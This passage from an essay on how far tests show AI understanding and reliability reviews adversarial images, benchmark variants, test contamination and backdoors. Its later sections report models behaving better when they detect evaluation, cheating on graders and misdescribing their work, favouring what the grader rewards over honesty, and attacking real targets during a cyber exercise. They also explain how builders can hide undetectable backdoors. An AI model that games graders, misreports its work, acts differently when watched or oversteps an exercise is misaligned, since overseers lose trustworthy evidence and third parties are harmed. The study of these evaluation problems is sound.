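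Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could still deny that the model understood chess. But a critic who says it only repeats patterns from its training games would have to name a pattern that predicts both results. The Othello model trained on random games comes closest to meeting this combined standard, though nobody has reported testing it against an adversary as strong as Balogh and Jelasity's.

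Agreement on failure would also be informative. If a model breaks the rules under attack and correcting its internal board doesn't help, it probably hasn't learned the relevant rule properly. If correcting the board does help, as correcting the position helped the taxi model, its developers should work on how it keeps track of the game. An accurate internal map is of little use to a passenger when the model loses track of the taxi's position.

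## Do failures on altered inputs show a lack of understanding?

An adversary had to steer the game into unfamiliar positions to make the chess models break the rules. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories such as "panda" or "school bus", can fail even on a picture that looks ordinary. If someone changes the pixels in a picture of a panda by an amount too small to notice, the network can classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. No person who knew what a panda was would make that error. Whether it shows that the network doesn't know what a panda is depends on what causes the error and on how people would do under the same conditions.

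### How a tiny change flips a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first demonstration in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for a picture and searched for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network give it that label. They found a change that worked for every picture they tried, on every network, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. One network, AlexNet, labelled a series of different photographs "ostrich" after such changes.

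Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its score to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness isn't specific to one network's training.

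Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster method and an explanation. When developers train a network, they measure its error with a number called the loss, and adjust the network's weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way to move each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε:

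altered picture = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99% confidence after it.

A very simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. The attacker moves each input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, which falls by

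10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

The attack lowers the picture's score from 5 to −5. If the attacker had moved each input up or down at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have changed by only about 0.1. The size of the drop also depends on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same attack would have lowered the score by 0.1, but pictures have many pixels, and each one is an input.

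This explanation is incomplete for deep networks, which behave like the simple classifier only within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many such regions. The attack still works on deep networks, and training on altered pictures only partly protects them. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, such training cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. More than a decade later, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes networks as far less robust than human vision.

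### Patterns that people can't see

Goodfellow and colleagues took these errors as a sign that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, as Mancoridis and colleagues later did with language models.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks had learned real patterns in photographs, which are too faint for people to see but help predict the label. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, so it uses these too, and an adversary can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

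They defined such patterns for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns a picture into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each picture. The faint patterns are useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct label. They built a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an existing network labelled it "cat", then give it the label "cat" in the training set, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small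 pictures in ten categories, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures.

In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers relabelled whole categories of altered pictures, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get every test picture wrong. The network trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the invisible changes, and these must resemble something in real pictures of cats. This would also explain why one altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar patterns.

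Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns lose most of their usefulness under other kinds of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one network. The patterns can also be recognisable to people. The changes that fool a single network look like noise, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes from several networks, and the average for a picture of a tree frog was visibly frog-shaped.

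So at least some of these errors come from real regularities in the pictures. That makes them harder to dismiss as malfunctions, but it doesn't show that the network understands what a cat is. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays was a real regularity too, and it had nothing to do with lungs. If an invisible pattern in cat photographs comes from the fine texture of fur, the network has picked up something about cats that we can't see. If it comes from the way people photograph cats or store the files, the pattern is a shortcut. Testing the network on more photographs from the same collection can't tell us which it is, but testing it on photographs from other cameras and places might.

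### Whether people would make the same errors

Babies apparently drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care with machines before concluding that an odd error shows a lack of knowledge. Sometimes this means testing both under similar limitations, by giving the machine human limitations or giving people the machine's.

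A classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye. Some adversarial changes are too small for the screen to display, so a person's failure to be fooled by them is not evidence about how people recognise objects. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues designed adversarial changes to fool networks that received images through a model of the human retina. To make several networks classify a cat as a dog at once, the changes had to include features that looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

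Zhou and Firestone tested people under a restriction that networks face, which is having to choose from a fixed list of labels. They used patterns that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. For example, a network labels a pattern of black, white and grey bars "crossword puzzle", where most of us would describe the bars. When people had to choose from a few of the network's labels, they chose the same one as the network more often than expected by chance.

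*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed these results and disputed how Zhou and Firestone had tested them. The agreement stayed above chance, but that is a low standard. If the choice is between a crossword and a bagel, most people will choose the crossword for a pattern of squares, even if they would never have thought of a crossword themselves. People can often work out why a network chose a label without being inclined to make the same mistake.

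The limited list of labels also can't explain every failure. Salvatore and colleagues measured how much the pictures that a network confidently puts in one category vary. Each picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. Real pictures of one kind of object vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, but the pictures that a standard network labelled as that object with over 90% confidence varied in about 3,060. Many of those pictures look like static. The network's "cat" category therefore spreads through almost the whole space of possible pictures, so a picture of anything else is never far from one the network would call a cat.

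Salvatore and colleagues found the same thing with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches any piece of text, so the result can't be explained only by this network having ten labels and no way to answer "none of these". They counted only pictures that matched the text about twice as well as real photographs usually do, and these still filled nearly all of the space. Among 18 networks, the ones with narrower categories were harder to fool, but even the most robust had categories far broader than ours.

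I think this is the best evidence in the dispute that networks and people have different concepts of "cat", because neither differences in eyesight nor a limited choice of answers explains it.

 

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that comparisons of people and models on altered pictures have generally found systematic differences, even when people had unlimited time to look.

The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction, when an alteration changes the right answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports, as a preliminary observation, that changes that fooled one unusually robust classifier often also altered what people saw. Standard scoring of such attacks would count those answers as the classifier's mistakes.

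### Altered school mathematics

Eyesight matters much less with word problems, because a reader can see every change. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 school problems from the GSM8K test and making 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 language models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. Scores also fell when the researchers added an irrelevant clause, such as a remark about the size of fruit that only had to be counted. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

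Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range of numbers was not significantly different. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

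Larger numbers would also explain why so many models got worse together. They all tried the same 100 originals, so if the new versions were slightly harder, every model would tend to lose a few points without having memorised anything. We wouldn't conclude that a pupil can't reason because they can work out 7 × 6 but slip on 73 × 68. But a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 problems are too few to detect a small one.

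The remaining drops had different causes. The model phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably set the problems up correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma-2b no longer did worse when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. Only two models seemed to depend mainly on patterns from their training. A single average score would have hidden these differences. But the models were small and are now old, and Długosz and colleagues didn't test the irrelevant clauses.

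Before drawing conclusions from errors on problems with an irrelevant clause, a tester also has to rule out that any extra text would have lowered accuracy as much. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added neutral filler to problems. In one version, the filler was as long as the extra clause in a harder set of problems, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 when they reasoned step by step. The irrelevant clauses may differ in length from that filler, but a much larger drop would be hard to attribute to extra text alone.

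Rotating a chess position is a purer alteration because it doesn't make any arithmetic harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed the pawns from chess positions and rotated the board by 180 degrees. Only pawns have a fixed direction of movement, so each position should have the same value after rotation, and the researchers kept only pairs that the chess engine Stockfish rated as nearly equal. Six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then evaluated 500 pairs. Even the most consistent model rated the two positions within three pawns' value of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models also often declared the rotated position illegal.

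Inconsistency of this kind isn't enough to show that a system doesn't understand chess. Stockfish plays far better than any person, but earlier studies cited by Hu and colleagues found that it also sometimes rates equivalent positions differently, and that it becomes much more consistent when it searches further ahead. The case against the language models is stronger because they also called legal positions illegal, which is a mistake about the rules, or at least about where the pieces are.

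### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models handle small changes of wording much better, but they still fail some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model is shown a picture of a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets, each with an original and three variants that change, for example, the names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture.

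The researchers gave each model every question six times. They then worked out how often it would be right on one try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The second standard is strict, because a model that gets one question right on five of its six tries has only a one-in-three chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all correct.

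The table gives the results for the five best models. The last two columns use the 16-answer standard.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
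| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

On average, these five models met the 16-answer standard for 86% of the sets. Their scores on mathematics and symbols suggest that the best models no longer have much difficulty with new names and numbers. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. More time to reason did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score on mathematics and symbols fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

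These figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also kept a set only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

Even after that selection, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably aren't independent, but we shouldn't assume that people would meet this standard without testing them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

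A reviewer attributed every human error on these questions to the person rather than to a faulty question. Some human errors on the wider set of candidate questions resemble the models' errors. For example, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. In 8% of the models' wrong answers, a model similarly accepted a false premise, or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle despite a change to an important detail.

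Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail, it is rarely because they lack the ability. Part of their evidence is that these models nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers right. That is weak evidence, since someone guessing at random among four options would get at least one right 99% of the time.

The better evidence is that failing one question hardly predicts failing its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical question correctly on all four attempts. If failures were independent, it would do this for every question in 77.4% of the four-question sets. The actual figure was 80.5%. A model that couldn't count, for example, should fail most of the counting questions in a set, so its failures would cluster much more than this.

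But many of the failures were consistent rather than random. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers between them. That variant is hard for models, and it may be hard for people too. Giving the variants to people would be an easy way to find out.

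### When a failure counts against understanding

A failure, like a pass, is weak evidence if somebody picked it out of many tries and posted only that one online. Several failures on questions chosen in advance are much better evidence. Suppose a system that understands a task still slips on 5% of tries, while a system that doesn't understand it fails on 80%. If a system fails four variants out of four, slips are a very poor explanation, because they would produce that result about six times in a million, compared with 41% of the time for a system without understanding.

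Those four failures could still share a cause unrelated to understanding, such as a picture too blurred to read. The tester therefore has to remove the likely obstacles and see whether the failure remains. For phi-2 the obstacle was arithmetic, and the failure went away. Firestone gives an example where the failure remained. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. The networks could learn whether two shapes were touching, but even after training they did little better than chance at telling same from different. They had only two possible answers, just as people do, and poor eyesight couldn't explain the result, because people found the task trivial. The result is therefore good evidence that those networks hadn't learned the concept of same and different.

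A failure is also stronger evidence of a lack of understanding if the wrong answer is the one a particular shallow method would give. A model that miscounts mugs by one might be counting properly but have missed a mug behind another. But if a model answers an altered riddle with the standard answer to the original, it has probably matched the riddle to one in its training text. If it keeps doing this with other riddles, even after being told to read carefully, it is hard to believe that it follows what the riddles say.

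By these standards, an error caused by an invisible change to a photograph is weaker evidence against understanding than it first appears, since the network may be using a real pattern that we can't see. Confidently labelling static as a cat is stronger evidence, because no pattern in the static could come from a cat. The vision errors in Humanity's First Exam are mostly evidence of poor perception and don't tell us much about whether a model understands counting, particularly if it counts correctly when the same objects appear as a list of words.

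All of these failures count against reliability if users will meet such inputs or an adversary can supply them. Their cause still matters to anyone who wants to prevent them. If a model makes random errors on 5% of tries, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate to about 0.7%. Asking again won't help if the model misreads the same picture in the same way every time.

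## How far does a clean test record predict behaviour in use?

Suppose a bank tests a new program on 3,000 loan applications and finds nothing wrong with any of its decisions. The bank wants to know how often the program will go wrong on next month's applications. With no errors to examine, it has only the number 3,000 to go on. How much the bank can infer from that number depends on where the applications came from, whether the program had been exposed to them before, and who built the program.

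### The rule of three

The tester's best case is a set of independent trials, drawn at random from the same inputs that the system will meet in use. If the system fails on a share p of those inputs, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, the limit is the p at which a clean record would happen 5% of the time:

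(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A single failure among the 3,000 would have raised that limit to about one in 630.

The rule gives a cautious upper limit, and the bank may prefer a best guess. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked one out in the eighteenth century for someone who knows nothing about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, the program therefore has an even chance of getting through about 3,000 more without an error, but only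 a 0.3% chance of getting through a million. Someone can be more hopeful if they have good reason, apart from the trials, to expect a low failure rate.

An error rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a program that sorts emails but is far too high for one that flies an aircraft. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to 342 years. Aviation requirements can be stricter, allowing a flight-critical component at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

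Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is to watch failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate, but they found that this still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one version can cover for another.

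The second method depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But suppose both teams misread the same line of the specification, so that one in every thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second. The joint failure rate is then a hundred times higher. Testers could rule this out only by waiting for joint failures, which would take as long as testing one very reliable program.

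Other specialists in software safety agree that testing can support only limited claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, although such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

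The trials also have to be independent, and trials with similar questions may not be. If the 3,000 trials are 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the system gets all the rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

### When the inputs change

The rule of three limits the failure rate on inputs like those in the test. If some kinds of input become more common in use, so may failures. Let r be the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in testing. Then

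failure rate in use ≤ r × failure rate in testing.

This holds because a failure rate is the total frequency of the inputs on which the system fails. If none of those frequencies grows more than r-fold, their total can't either. But r can be large. The positions where the taxi model most often got lost were 54 times as common in one test as in ordinary rides. With r = 54, the bank's limit of one in a thousand rises to about one in nineteen.

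An adversary can make r enormous. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. A million random trials would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault. For a 95% chance, testers would need three trillion trials, which would take 95 years at a thousand trials a second. An adversary who finds the input some other way can use it every time, which makes r a trillion and the limit useless.

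Adversaries often have ways to find failures other than trying random inputs. The attackers who altered pictures of pandas calculated whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and the Go adversaries trained against a frozen copy of their opponent. A clean record on random inputs doesn't measure how hard it is to find failures with such methods.

To measure that, the tester has to count attackers instead of inputs. Suppose ten independent teams each spend a month attacking the program and all of them fail. The approximation 3/n is a little too high for so few trials, so the tester uses the exact formula, which gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. The bank can be 95% confident only that at least about three quarters of such teams would fail. If a thousand of them might attack the program, about 260 could still succeed.

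### When the test questions were in the training data

A model can also get a clean record by remembering answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, has this problem. As Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

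If a tester knows how many questions a model has seen, the correction is simple. Suppose the model answers every question it has seen correctly and gets a share a of the others right. If it has seen a share c of the questions, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a.

A model that scores 90% on a test may have seen some of the questions in training. If it answered all of those correctly, its accuracy on the rest was 83% if it had seen 40% of the questions, and 50% if it had seen 80%. In a clean record, too, only the unseen questions count as trials. If the bank's program had trained on 2,000 of the 3,000 applications, only 1,000 would count, and the upper limit on its failure rate would triple to 0.3%.

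In practice the tester usually doesn't know c, because developers rarely publish their training text and a question can get into it indirectly, for example through a forum post that discusses the answer. If the tester can't rule out that the model had seen every question, the test record puts no upper limit on how often the model could fail on new ones.

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lower a model's score when they reject correct solutions, but they can also give an advantage to a model that has seen the original solution. If a test accepts only solutions with some detail that the task never mentions, a good programmer who solves the problem another way will fail, while the model can reproduce the detail from memory and pass. A pass on such a question may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

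### When the model recognises the test

A clean test record can be a poor guide to a language model's behaviour in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Similarly, speed camera records don't show how fast drivers go elsewhere if they slow down only for cameras. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each one came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability*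 (2026) adds that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 newer models, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

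These scores depend on the method. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes worked badly for another, and models' ratings of how test-like a transcript was varied with which model had written it. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when prompted, not how often it does so unprompted. In a separate experiment, six models mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time.

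Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it showed that it knew its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when it mentioned an alignment test, but Apollo traced this to differences between the test situations, so the awareness may not have caused the better behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites more direct evidence from experiments in which removing the model's reasoning about being tested could make covert actions more common.

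In a small experiment from November 2026, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The models were also told about the test, which is different from working out for themselves that they are being tested.

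Still, the rest of peralice's results suggest that Fable 5.2's record on planted temptations made it look more honest than it was. It cheated in about 10% of those runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had accidental flaws, and peralice's overall impression was that it exploited weak grading and overstated its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

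Developers now report evaluation awareness in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating an audit as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair objection because readers can't tell from the percentage alone how far to correct the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company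 believes.

If a tester discarded the affected transcripts, 3,000 clean trials would shrink by 43% to 1,710, and the limit would rise modestly, from one in a thousand to about one in 570. The bigger problem is that the discarded trials may be the only ones of their kind. Extreme situations are often the easiest to recognise as tests, because few real users put a model in a position to blackmail somebody.

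Anthropic did not publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, murder or framing someone for a financial crime. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model's responses often identified the scenario as a test. Because the set contained many variants of only three stories, Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the rest as well. This left almost no usable trials, however many Anthropic ran. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's responses mentioned being tested too often.

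A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

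Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A tester who relied on those answers would have expected it to behave much better. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model seems to think the situation is not real, and their results support that advice.

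Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement. If awareness caused it, the newer models' results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

### When the model has learned what the grader wants

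Developers train today's leading models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could get high scores by learning either what its developers want or what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so a clean record on such tests has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the tester distinguish them.

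In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what it expects the grader to reward. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy switches to the way its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

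To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots tended to follow the grader more than earlier ones did.

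In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
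|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot's honesty depended far more than the earlier one's on what it expected the grader to reward. A tester who saw only the condition where the grader supposedly rewarded honesty would have missed this. In that condition, the later snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time and the earlier one 76%, so the later one would have looked better.

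These snapshots were never released, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents pushed the models towards the grader. But they cite signs of related behaviour in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training runs, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested that it was tracking a grader, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning grew during training, and suppressing the internal signal for the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores.

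If a model does whatever its grader rewards, adding more tests of the same kind won't help. Punishing it for a failure may not help either, because it may learn only that this behaviour loses points in this setting. The useful trials are those where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want, and testers may have very few of them.

### When somebody planted the fault

The faults described so far arose by accident, but a builder can also put one in deliberately. The bank example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which a hypothetical bank pays an outside company to train its loan program. The bank can check the program's accuracy on its own applications, so the company can't deliver a program that is generally inaccurate. But the company could include a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that responds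 to a secret key. Anyone with the key could guarantee an application's approval by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest builder can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from the classifier's outputs. This holds for any training method. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on them. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Within that limit, the tester may submit any inputs and use each answer to choose the next one.

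The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone else can check the signature but can't produce one. The backdoored program treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the builder chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer as an honest program. To find an input on which the two programs differ, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, and no efficient method can do that if the signature scheme is secure.

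Suppose one string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature. A tester who had tried a billion random strings every second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a valid one. The theorem is much stronger, because it covers clever searches as well as random ones.

The same result also covers tests of robustness. Even if a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a dishonest builder could replace one with a classifier that a small change to any input could fool. No efficient tester could distinguish the two by their outputs.

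The tester might do better by looking inside the program. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check in this construction, so an inspector might notice it, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, they also built backdoors that even full inspection doesn't reveal. In these, the builder tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the proofs rely on further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. This second result may not carry over to large language models, which are much deeper and go through far more training after their random start.

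The theorem shows that a dishonest builder could hide a backdoor, but it doesn't show how common this is. A clean record still supports the usual limit on errors with ordinary applications, because a backdoored program has to be as accurate on those as an honest one. But the record doesn't change the probability of a backdoor, however many trials it includes. If the bank thought there was a 1% chance that the company was dishonest in this way, it should still think so after 3,000 clean trials.

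### What a record of real use adds

People learn which systems to trust by using them, and a record of real use avoids several of these problems. Its inputs are the ones users actually send. Next month's applications can't have been in the training data, and the record includes any attacks people have already tried. A planted backdoor also leaves evidence once somebody uses it. The bank would have the altered application on file, and the bad loan would draw attention to it. If the bank changed the last digits and submitted the application again, the signature would no longer be valid and the decision might be reversed.

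Real use also provides far more trials. A service that handles a million requests a day reaches three billion in a little over eight years. If none of them failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a billion.

That calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of them, a record with no reported failures gives a limit of about

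3/(d × n).

With a million uses and d = 1%, the limit is one in 3,300 instead of one in 330,000. Failures that look like successes are especially easy to miss. In the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. When peralice first read these runs, the grader seemed to be wrong.

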